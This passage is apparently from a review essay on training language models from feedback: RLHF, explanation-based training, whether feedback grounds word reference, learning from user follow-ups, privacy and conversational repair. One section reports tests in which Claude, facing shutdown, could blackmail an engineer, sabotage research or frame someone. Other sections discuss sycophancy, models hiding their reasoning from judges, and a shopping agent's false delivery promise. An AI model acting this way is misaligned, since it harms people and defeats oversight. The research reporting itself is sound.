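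People's direct judgements therefore cover a smaller part of the process than they did for InstructGPT, though Kutasov and colleagues don't quantify the change. People still write the principles and decide which failures to look for, and Anthropic still uses a preference model. Even the design of training methods is becoming automatic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The agents aimed to score well on public benchmarks, so someone else had already decided what counted as success.

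### Giving reasons as well as judgements

A preference shows which reply was better but not why. Similarly, "wrong" gave Rubavičius's robot less information than "No, this is a cylinder". Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without reasons in a study of conduct.

Researchers tested Claude in fictional dilemmas. In one, it learns from company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Other tests give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI refused very similar temptations only reduced this rate to 15%.

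The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as one to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty. They deleted the instruction before training. The AI in these transcripts also refused, but was more likely to discuss its values and explain its decision. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

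They got the same improvement from much less text by training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Although Claude was never the one tempted, 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The improvement depended on the final rewriting step, without which Claude misbehaved in 19% of cases, barely less than before training.

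Both sets of transcripts consisted of examples, so this was not a direct comparison of explanations with ratings. The added instructions may also have improved the replies in ways other than giving reasons. But the first result is hard to explain if showing the right action is enough, since all 10,000 of those transcripts showed it.

One problem with training on examples is that many different principles fit the same ones. Wittgenstein made a similar claim about teaching words by pointing. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended principles before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents described.

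Anthropic's results don't show that explanation reliably solves the problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalizes poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier findings. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of a test improved scores on that test but not results on the broader audit, and they don't fully understand why their better methods worked.

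A model may also give a good explanation that isn't the reason it acted. In Kutasov and colleagues' examples, the reasons were part of the AI's response to the user. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a judge who reads only the text sees less of how the model reached its answer. All these experiments measured how a model behaves under temptation, so they don't show whether giving reasons would also help a model understand an ordinary request.

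### A rater who wasn't there

In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the labellers had not written most of the requests. The researchers told them to infer what the user wanted as best they could, and acknowledged that they might guess wrong. Because the labellers had only the words of each request to go on, the reward model learns what labellers think such a request usually means, not what the particular user meant. An AI judge that reads the same words has the same problem, however carefully it applies its principles.

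Unlike the leader in Suhr and Artzi's game, the labeller also has nothing at stake. They move on to the next request and never learn whether the advice worked or the code ran, which makes it hard to tell a useful reply from a convincing one and can encourage sycophancy. The person who made the request may find out within minutes whether the reply helped, and their next message may show it, but a rating of a single reply is made without that message.

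In Ouyang and colleagues' reinforcement learning, each episode ended once the model had replied to a request and the reply had been scored. If the model asked "Grey or white?", nobody answered, so it couldn't earn a reward by then bringing the right slab. The score for the question came from a reward model trained on the judgements of people who couldn't see what the answer would have been. The researchers had also told labellers to skip requests where the task was very unclear. This is a sensible way to collect reliable judgements, but it removes many of the cases in which a question would have been the best reply.

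Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. each kept a chat room open where labellers could ask questions, because written instructions alone didn't settle what counted as a good reply. The researchers and labellers worked that out in conversation, but the reward model received only the resulting choices.

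## Whether human feedback changes what a model's words mean

RLHF could change what a model's words mean, or only which replies it tends to give. An experiment on grammar suggests that feedback makes a model use language more like a person, and some philosophers argue that feedback can connect a model's words to things in the world.

### Making the same mistakes as people

English speakers sometimes say "The dog with the cats are", matching the verb to the nearer noun. They are most likely to do this when the subject is singular and the noun in between is plural. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues tested whether human feedback leads a model to make mistakes in the same kinds of sentences. They compared two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, a base model trained only to predict text and a later one with RLHF. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, with instructions like those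 given to people in an earlier experiment, and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "is" or "are".

They varied whether each noun was singular or plural, and whether the second noun came in a relative clause ("who ate the cakes") or a prepositional phrase ("with the cats"). Together with filler sentences, this made nine types. Across the nine types, the base model's accuracy had almost no correlation with people's (−0.04), while the RLHF model's had a correlation of 0.86. Yet on sentences like "The dog with the cats", the base model chose the right verb 97% of the time and the RLHF model only 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

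Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues conclude that a little feedback partly overrode what the model had learned from a huge amount of text. They suggest that the text already contained such mistakes, that the base model rarely reproduced them, and that raters may unconsciously have preferred replies with mistakes in them. For RLHF to make the mistakes more common, either the raters must have preferred the wrong verb or the mistakes were a side effect of rewarding something else. If the raters had merely overlooked the mistakes, the right and wrong verbs would have earned the same reward, and RLHF would have left their relative probabilities unchanged. The researchers also doubt that feedback causes these mistakes in people, so the model and people may make them for different reasons.

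The correlation is weak evidence about feedback. It rests on nine points, with one completion per sentence, and it shows only that people and the RLHF model found the same types of sentence relatively hard. The base model's low correlation came partly from its difficulty with relative clauses. It did almost as badly on "The dogs who ate the cakes" as on "The dogs who ate the cake", even though both nouns in the first are plural and nothing should mislead it. Perhaps it handled the instructions poorly, since a model trained only to predict text has not learned to follow them. Learning to follow instructions could have made the RLHF model's results look more human, though this wouldn't explain its mistakes with "The dog with the cats".

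The models may also differ in ways other than feedback training. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues say only that RLHF is "seemingly" the main difference, and OpenAI released the second model more than two years after the first. A better test would compare one model just before and just after feedback training, using many more sentences. The researchers call their results preliminary, and both models are now several generations old.

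In another respect, feedback may make models less like people. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who mostly assumed that everyone shared their own. They also cite evidence that models' concepts vary less than a human population's, and that alignment training reduces the variety further. A model could therefore become more like a typical speaker and still get worse at representing the range of meanings that different speakers have.

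### States that training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's words refer to anything, apart from what people read into them. They apply a theory that philosophers developed for brains, in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it does. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges was useful. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and firing when there is no edge is an error.

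Language models meet the first condition fairly easily. The text they are trained on carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. The models get this information indirectly, but most people have also learned about enriched uranium only from what others say, and they can still talk about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Feedback can add a different standard, such as accuracy. If raters prefer accurate answers, training strengthens the states that help the model give them, because those states carry information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states have the function of tracking the facts. The model can still make things up, just as a neuron that detects edges can fire when no edge is present.

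Grindrod objected in 2024 that feedback is relatively marginal, since most of a model's impressive abilities come from pretraining, and that it would be odd if feedback determined whether a model's words refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and reference are separate, since many simple organisms have states that represent things. They argue that feedback matters because it introduces a standard of success that depends on how the world is, even if it adds little to what the model can do.

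They accept a strange consequence of this reply. Suppose one model goes through pretraining and then feedback, while another happens to reach the same parameters through pretraining alone. The two models would answer every question identically. Yet any states that owe their reference to feedback would refer only in the first model, because the second has no history of selection by feedback. So no one could tell from a model's answers alone whether feedback has changed what its words refer to.

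Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model only on records of moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal activations encoded which squares each player held. When they altered the activations so that one of the opponent's pieces counted as the model's own, the predicted moves changed accordingly. Tracking the board helped the model predict moves, so training would have selected for it. Most text doesn't follow such strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to be enough only in limited domains.

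Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the right thing to ask about but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's later Brains Blog post worries that their conditions are too easy to meet, noting that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple automatic controller for a machine to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory may well imply that such a controller represents something. That would be less surprising than it sounds, since they don't claim that representing a thing involves understanding it.

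### Accuracy or approval

Raters can reward only what they believe to be accurate. Suppose they judge answers to 100 questions, know the truth about 90 of them, and share a misconception about each of the other 10. A model whose states track the truth would get 90 answers approved, while one whose states track the raters' beliefs would get 100. Training would therefore favour states that track belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their argument to training in which factual accuracy is an explicit criterion, but telling raters to reward accuracy doesn't enable them to recognize it. Raters may also approve of an answer because it sounds right.

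This is a serious problem for the claim that feedback ties a model's words to the facts, but less so for the claim that feedback ties them to something outside the text, because people's beliefs and preferences are part of the world too. If training preserves a state because it predicts what people will approve of, the same theory implies that the state represents approval. An answer about uranium might then depend both on states that represent uranium and on states that represent what people like to hear about it. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of a model's states may be "alien", because the states may track whatever matters for prediction or reward without matching human concepts.

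Raters also approve of the true answer much of the time, as they do for 90 of the 100 questions here. No model can learn the raters' opinion on every possible question separately, and when raters are well informed, the facts are a good guide to what they will approve. Some training replaces the rater with a direct test, such as running a program to see whether it works. Feedback is therefore most likely to select for truth on subjects where someone can check the answer.

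### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that reference may not depend on what training selects for. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which said that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the one substantial thing he believes about "Peano" is true only of Gödel.

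Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace Luke's sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone, because the pattern would have no such history. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because the word has a history and the speaker relies on experts to tell the trees apart.

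The text that a language model learns from has this kind of history, whether or not the model can discover it. Mandelkern and Linzen use this point against the argument that reference can't come from form alone. It doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which is about whether a learner could find out what words refer to. The word "coconut", sent by the octopus, might refer to coconuts even if the octopus couldn't pick one out.

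Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and therefore whether its words refer. Membership might require an implicit intention to use words as the community does. Young children seem to meet this requirement without ever thinking about reference, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against setting a higher standard for machines.

They end with the story of Izzy, a person isolated since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber who communicates only through a screen of text. Izzy learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is a human being who wants something and exchanges messages with others. The story therefore gives more support to the claim that a model's words refer to things if the model has learned from conversation than if it has only processed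 stored text.

Baggio and Murphy published what they call an "internalist rejoinder" in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026. Internalists generally hold that meaning depends on what is in the speaker's mind, so a word's history would not be enough to give it meaning. Luke is a difficult case for them because so little in his mind singles out Peano. An internalist could answer that Luke knows what names are for and intends to use this one as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require an intention of this kind, so the two sides may be closer than they appear. They could still disagree about whether a language model has such an intention.

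### Text, feedback and action

These positions differ about what each kind of training contributes.

| What reference depends on | Model trained only on text | Model trained with feedback | Model that acts in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for carrying information (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Its words may refer in limited domains | They refer where feedback selects for accuracy | Acting helps only if its results shape training |
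| A word's history in a community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Its words refer if it belongs to the community | Feedback matters only if it affects membership | Acting isn't necessary |
| What is in the speaker's mind (internalism in general) | Its words refer only if it has the right concepts or intentions | Feedback matters only if it helps to produce them | Acting matters only if it helps to produce them |

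The objection about approval is based on the first of these theories but predicts that feedback will instead make some states represent what raters like. It applies less to a robot trained on physical success, because people's opinions of an attempt don't change whether the robot dropped the slab.

Putting a language model in a robot doesn't necessarily give it this kind of training. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the robot's body therefore has no effect on what the model's words refer to. The model may receive useful information about the room during use, but only training can give its states a new function. RT-2, by contrast, was trained further to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve physical goals. Because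 of those goals, its training could select for states that carry information about objects.

Researchers could test part of the selection theory by comparing a model's internal states before and after feedback. They would need to ask questions on which the facts and the raters' beliefs differ, then check whether the states that feedback strengthened track the facts or the beliefs. Changing those states should also change the model's answers, as with the Othello model. This test could show what feedback had selected for, but not whether words refer because of selection.

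### Reference without usefulness

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's words refer, if this isn't evidence that the model understands language. Someone who wants help from the model gains little. Luke refers to Peano but would be a poor person to ask about the history of logic. The model that reached its parameters by coincidence would be exactly as helpful as its twin, even if fewer of its words referred to anything.

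A model also has to work out what a particular speaker means, and Cheng and Cotterell note that researchers have studied this less than reference. For example, an assistant whose word "slab" refers to slabs still needs context to know which slab to bring.

The dispute over accuracy and approval has practical consequences. If a builder asks whether a cracked slab will bear a person's weight, and the model answers yes because raters tended to prefer reassuring replies, the slab may break whether or not the model's word "slab" refers to it.

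## Learning from what users say next

A user's next message often shows whether a reply worked, but InstructGPT's labellers never saw it. Suppose a user types "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", the model replies "YES, water is wet.", and the user writes "I said YES or NO only." Nobody has rated the reply, but the message is evidence of a mistake, because the user would have no reason to repeat an instruction the model had followed. It also narrows down the mistake, since the user objects to the extra words and not to "YES".

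What a person says or does after a reply is evidence about that reply, called implicit feedback, whereas a rating or a thumbs-up is explicit feedback. Chen and colleagues' shape-selecting model learned from its partners' reactions, but in a game where both sides knew the goal. In an ordinary chat, the next message could be a complaint, a new request or a detail the person hadn't thought to mention.

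### Feedback in chat logs

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from people's chats with language models, and found more of it in newer chats. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a model to sort such feedback into five types. The user may repeat or rephrase the request, point out a mistake and correct it, point out a mistake without correcting it, ask for clarification, or express approval.

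A popular product can collect a lot of feedback even if only a small share of conversations contain any. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset drawn from 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which 38,992, or about 4%, contained feedback. Some of it was as vague as "wrong". If people had ten million conversations a day with a model, then at that rate about 400,000 would contain feedback, roughly six times the number of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues' labellers made in total.

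This feedback is hard to learn from, however. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer, so it is a reasonable sign that something went wrong. A stronger model could use the feedback to improve a weaker model's reply, but the result was not necessarily better than an answer the stronger model wrote from scratch. Some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model rather than the user's feedback. Training on the feedback raised scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but not on a harder benchmark.

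### Rescoring a reply in hindsight

A model that reads "I said YES or NO only" can usually correct itself in its next reply, but the correction affects only that conversation. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to transfer it to the model's parameters, without ratings, a reward model or a rewritten reply. It works like this:

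1. The model gives a reply *y* to a conversation *x*, and the user responds with a follow-up *o*.
2. Software adds the follow-up to the original request, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.
3. The model doesn't write a new reply. It computes how probable each token of its old reply would have been if it had seen the follow-up beforehand.
4. Training makes a token more probable if the follow-up raised its probability, and less probable if the follow-up lowered it.

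The amount of reinforcement for token *i* is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)]

The numerator is the token's probability with the follow-up, and the denominator is its probability without it. Training then changes the parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

This is similar to the update for Suhr and Artzi's follower, but each token has its own value instead of a reward of 1 or −1.

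In the water example, suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 90% (all the probabilities here are invented). With the follow-up in view, it gives "YES" 95%, so A is log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05, and training slightly reinforces the word. The follow-up reduces the probability of the comma after "YES" from 60% to 3%, so A is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3, and training strongly discourages the comma. The next word, "water", might fall only from 80% to 60%, which gives about −0.29, because a sentence has to follow once the comma is there. The comma, where the reply went wrong, therefore gets the largest penalty. After enough such examples, the model should be more likely to stop after "YES" even before anyone complains.

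This training brings the model closer to what it would have done in hindsight, so Kleine Buening and colleagues call it self-distillation. In another of their examples, the user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative values. When a user asks for an email and then for 27 × 4, the values are close to zero, so the model would learn almost nothing from the change of subject.

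### Results from 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of real chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They started with a subset that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. About 14,000 conversations in this subset contained at least one follow-up, which gave about 50,000 exchanges. They trained four models on these exchanges and tested each model before and after training.

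AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's replies to a reference model's, correcting for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The hard prompts involve mathematics and coding. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
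| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, trained on demonstrations | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, also trained with DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably tell what the user wanted, since a model that misunderstands a complaint will learn the wrong thing from it.

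When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate GPT-4's logged replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the models' gains did not come from copying GPT-4. Filtering the conversations also mattered. Trained on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its score on hard prompts fell to 13.4.

The models were rescoring replies older models had written, so users were complaining about mistakes the models in training might not have made. A company that trained a model on its own users' conversations wouldn't have this problem. Programs and AI judges score the benchmarks, so the results don't show whether users would have had less to complain about.

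### Does this maximize the user's reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the method pursues what the user wants. It relies on two assumptions, which they describe as clearly idealized. One is that people choose their next message according to how much they will gain by sending it:

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o))

Here r(x, y, o) is the reward to the user of sending *o* after reply *y*, and the reward for the reply itself, r(x, y), is the average over the messages the user might send. The other assumption is that a model that sees the follow-up updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

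π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

If both hold, the log-ratio for a whole reply, averaged over possible follow-ups, equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y).

This result does not guarantee that the reply with the highest log-ratio has the highest reward, because Z here depends on the reply, unlike the Z(x) that cancelled out in DPO.

The assumption about Bayes' rule also conflicts with the water example. Suppose "YES" and "YES, water is wet" are equally likely, and users complain after 10% of the short replies and 90% of the long ones. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability that the reply was the long one from 50% to 90%, so a model that updated this way would reinforce the reply that drew the complaint. The method does the opposite because it prompts the model to use the follow-up as guidance, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments rather than the derivation.

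### Corrections and new information

Other methods turn the user's follow-up into a rating or a rewritten reply before training. A rating discards most of what the user said. A rewrite keeps more, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that a model asked to correct one fact may also change the organization or style, and training then teaches those changes too. Rescoring the original reply avoids this problem.

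All of these methods require choosing which follow-ups to learn from. Meta's 2025 method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, also uses WildChat. According to Sharma and colleagues, it distinguishes messages that revise the previous answer from those that start a new task, and only a minority of messages contain an explicit correction.

Users may ask for a change even when the answer wasn't wrong. In an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Nothing in the original request suggested this, so the model made no mistake. If training treated the message as a correction, the model might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. The researchers therefore asked another model whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users with the same question, and left out any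 feedback that it judged should not.

Li and colleagues' method, SLIFT, keeps some of the feedback that this filter would discard. It splits each message into parts and compares each part with the original request. A part is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer would have to satisfy it, as with a request to correct a false statement. It is a "Spec" if it asks for something compatible with the original request but optional, such as an analogy with a kitchen. Anything else is "Null", such as an unrelated request for a poem. When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real conversations, 19.4% of the parts were Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. By this count, users added preferences more than twice as often as they pointed out failures.

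SLIFT uses a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method to change the model's default replies based on Fix parts. A separate component learns from Spec parts. It reads a new request and the default reply, then either leaves the reply alone or suggests a refinement. When Li and colleagues instead used both kinds of feedback to change Ministral3-14B's default replies, the model scored 64.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 66.4 for the full method.

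They also tested several methods on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user. SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while the original hindsight method raised it only to 49.6. Training on pairs of better and worse replies lowered it slightly. But feedback was relevant, specific and actionable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks, compared with 50.4% of the tasks from real users, even though other researchers had already selected those conversations for their feedback. Results with simulated users are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

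Even a model that separates corrections from preferences can't learn from other people's conversations that this person is vegan.

### Learning from purchases

Actions can also be implicit feedback. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from an assistant that helps customers of the Chinese retailer JD.com find products. They first trained a model on about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase. The reward was 1 if the model ranked the purchased product first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, and so on through tenth place, with 0 for anything lower. They then trained the model on about 7,400 examples of what customers said or did next, using a method similar to Kleine Buening and colleagues'.

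Training on purchases improved the model's product rankings more, while training on follow-ups improved its handling of complaints more. The original model ranked the purchased product first in 26.8% of test sessions. This rose to 41.1% after training on purchases alone, 27.8% after training on follow-ups alone, and 42.1% after training on both. An AI judge decided that the original model's new replies to complaints resolved the customer's problem about 55% of the time. This rose to 57% with purchases alone and to 60% with either follow-ups alone or both.

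A purchase is good evidence that a product was acceptable, but customers can buy only what they have found, which depends partly on what the assistant recommended earlier. Silence is even harder to interpret. In one case, a customer wanted an outfit that could arrive the same day, and the assistant listed sets that would arrive the next day. The customer neither replied nor bought anything, which Zhang and colleagues treat as complete rejection. That is plausible here, but a customer might also leave for a reason unrelated to the recommendations.

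The trained model's answer to this customer shows a weakness in the test. The model recommended sets from some of the same brands and said it had selected them for same-day delivery. The AI judge counted the problem as resolved, although the original reply had listed sets from two of those brands as arriving the next day. The products may have been different, but a judge that only checks whether a reply addresses the complaint can reward a false promise.

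### Adapting to one person

A preference that would be wrong to apply to everyone may be right for the user who expressed it. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether a model could learn such preferences from simulated users. In one experiment, a language model played a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries and commented on each summary that Qwen3-4B wrote. The simulated user preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the preference after 250 exchanges, the model adapted.

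Real people give feedback much less often. If one conversation in 25 contained a piece of feedback, a person would need about 1,250 conversations to provide 50 pieces. A company would also have to store and update separate parameters for each user.

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to a person by adjusting its internal activations, leaving its parameters unchanged. The method records the activations during the model's first reply in a conversation and during its reply after a follow-up such as "make it shorter". The difference is a list of numbers representing how the reply changed. Averaging these differences over many conversations should cancel out topic-specific changes and leave those the person asks for repeatedly. When the person asks something new, the method adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations.

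In tests with 40 simulated users and new topics, the best version raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605. On the scale used in chess, this gap corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons with the unmodified model.

Another approach is to store preferences as text and learn which ones to retrieve. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, score the user's next message by checking for words such as "redo" or "thanks". The score adjusts a numerical profile of the user, and the profile influences which stored preferences the model receives. With simulated users, the method solved about as many mathematics and coding tasks as a strong alternative that wrote notes after each session, but it required less effort from the user. The reduced effort matters because people may give up on a task if they have to repeat their preferences.

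### Why users don't explain what went wrong

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about their use of conversational assistants. When a reply was wrong, participants often repeated the request, started a new chat, tried another model or did the work themselves. Some of the less experienced users did not know they could give feedback.

The researchers identified four barriers. The assistant loses track of the goal, so people have to keep explaining it. People can't easily check whether the assistant has used their feedback correctly. They find it hard to put the problem into words, and the assistant rarely asks questions that would help. Finally, they give too little information, partly because detailed feedback takes effort and may not work. One participant said that if a task had needed seven prompts before, "I probably won't even try anymore".

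These habits distort what a model can learn from logs. Someone who gives up leaves no follow-up, so the logs contain more feedback from people who thought a correction was worth the trouble. Treating silence as satisfaction would make this worse, because the most frustrated users may be the ones who leave without complaining. Hao and colleagues' scoring has a similar weakness, since it counts a user who continues without complaint as fairly satisfied, even if the user has stopped expecting anything better.

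Sharma and colleagues then built an interface that let users attach comments to particular passages, compare versions and get help with wording their feedback. Twenty people used both this interface and ChatGPT for writing tasks. With the new interface, the share of feedback that referred to the goal rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%. However, the feedback was not significantly clearer, and participants did not rate the resulting texts significantly higher. Nine of the 20 felt that they still carried the burden of giving the right feedback. Better tools can help users give more informative feedback, but users may not do the extra work if they see little benefit.

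### Consent and privacy

Someone who writes "I said YES or NO only" wants a shorter answer and may not know that the message could help train a model. People give implicit feedback without being asked, so giving it doesn't show that they consent to its use in training.

In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate replies in real ChatGPT conversations. Reviewers could see whole conversations, which sometimes included sensitive personal information, but not usernames. OpenAI said that it tried to remove personal details first but acknowledged that some could get through. A person who worked with the conversations doubted that users knew anyone was reading them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

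ChatGPT users can turn off a setting that allows OpenAI to train on their chats. But according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026), turning it off affects only new chats, so a person who learns about the practice after discussing an illness can't use the setting to withdraw that conversation. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data has the duty to inform users.

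Tying feedback to one person avoids using it to train a model for everyone, but the system still has to store something about that person. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found that about 65% of the memories ChatGPT had stored contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works, while about a third were more sensitive. IBTimes UK reports that summaries of these memories can give reviewers more context about a user.

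That context is intrusive, but it can help a reviewer judge a reply. For example, if someone asks for help with a letter to an employer about a medical condition, software could remove the condition before anyone reads the exchange, but the reviewer might then be unable to tell whether the letter explained it properly.

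## Asking, confirming and repairing in conversation

A complaint such as "I said YES or NO only" comes after a model has made a mistake. People talking to each other prevent many mistakes by checking as they go, and they fix others within a turn or two. Linguists call noticing and fixing such mistakes "repair".

### How speakers know they have been understood

Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she then answers "no". On this account, Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara had checked what he said, even though he had uttered all of it at the start.

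Barbara's reply also showed Alan where the problem was. A listener may not notice that anyone has spoken, may notice but not catch the words, may catch the words but not understand them, or may understand them. Barbara repeated only the end of the question, which indicated that she had understood the rest.

Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod or "uh huh", a reply that follows sensibly, or steady attention, rather than simply assuming that silence means understanding. If every acknowledgement had to be acknowledged in words, conversation could not progress. A sensible reply avoids this problem because it shows understanding and continues the conversation at the same time.

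How much evidence people want that they have been understood depends on what they are doing. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because a telephone number has to be exactly right. People also try to keep down the total work both partners do, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener help improve it, since planning a perfect one would take longer.

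The easiest way to confirm understanding depends on the medium. A nod takes almost no effort face to face, but typing "okay" takes more and may interrupt the other person. When it is harder to switch speakers, people try to do more in each turn. Switching is harder in typed conversation with a language model, so it makes some sense for the model to give longer replies than a person would give aloud.

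Repair works only if the partner acts on evidence of a misunderstanding. In *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use*, DeVault, Oved and Stone describe an early dialogue program called COREF, which referred to a rectangle as a square because its definition of a square was too loose. The user suggested "rectangle" and later objected that there was no square, but COREF ignored the objection and then described "the square" as solid. DeVault and colleagues argue that using a word meaningfully includes working to keep one's understanding of it in line with other people's, so COREF should have treated the objection as a reason to revise its definition.

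### Shorter names for familiar things

Once two people have agreed on a description, they can shorten it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 abstract figures, called tangrams, and one described their order so that the other could copy it. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time. One student first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater".

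On average, the describer used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. The number of turns fell from 3.7 to about one. The partner asked for more description in 36% of cases in the first round and 3% in the last. The pairs put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

Repetition alone may not produce this shorthand. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could reply. A speaker can safely say "the ice skater" to a partner who has accepted the phrase, but a newcomer might pick a different figure.

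### When a question is worth asking

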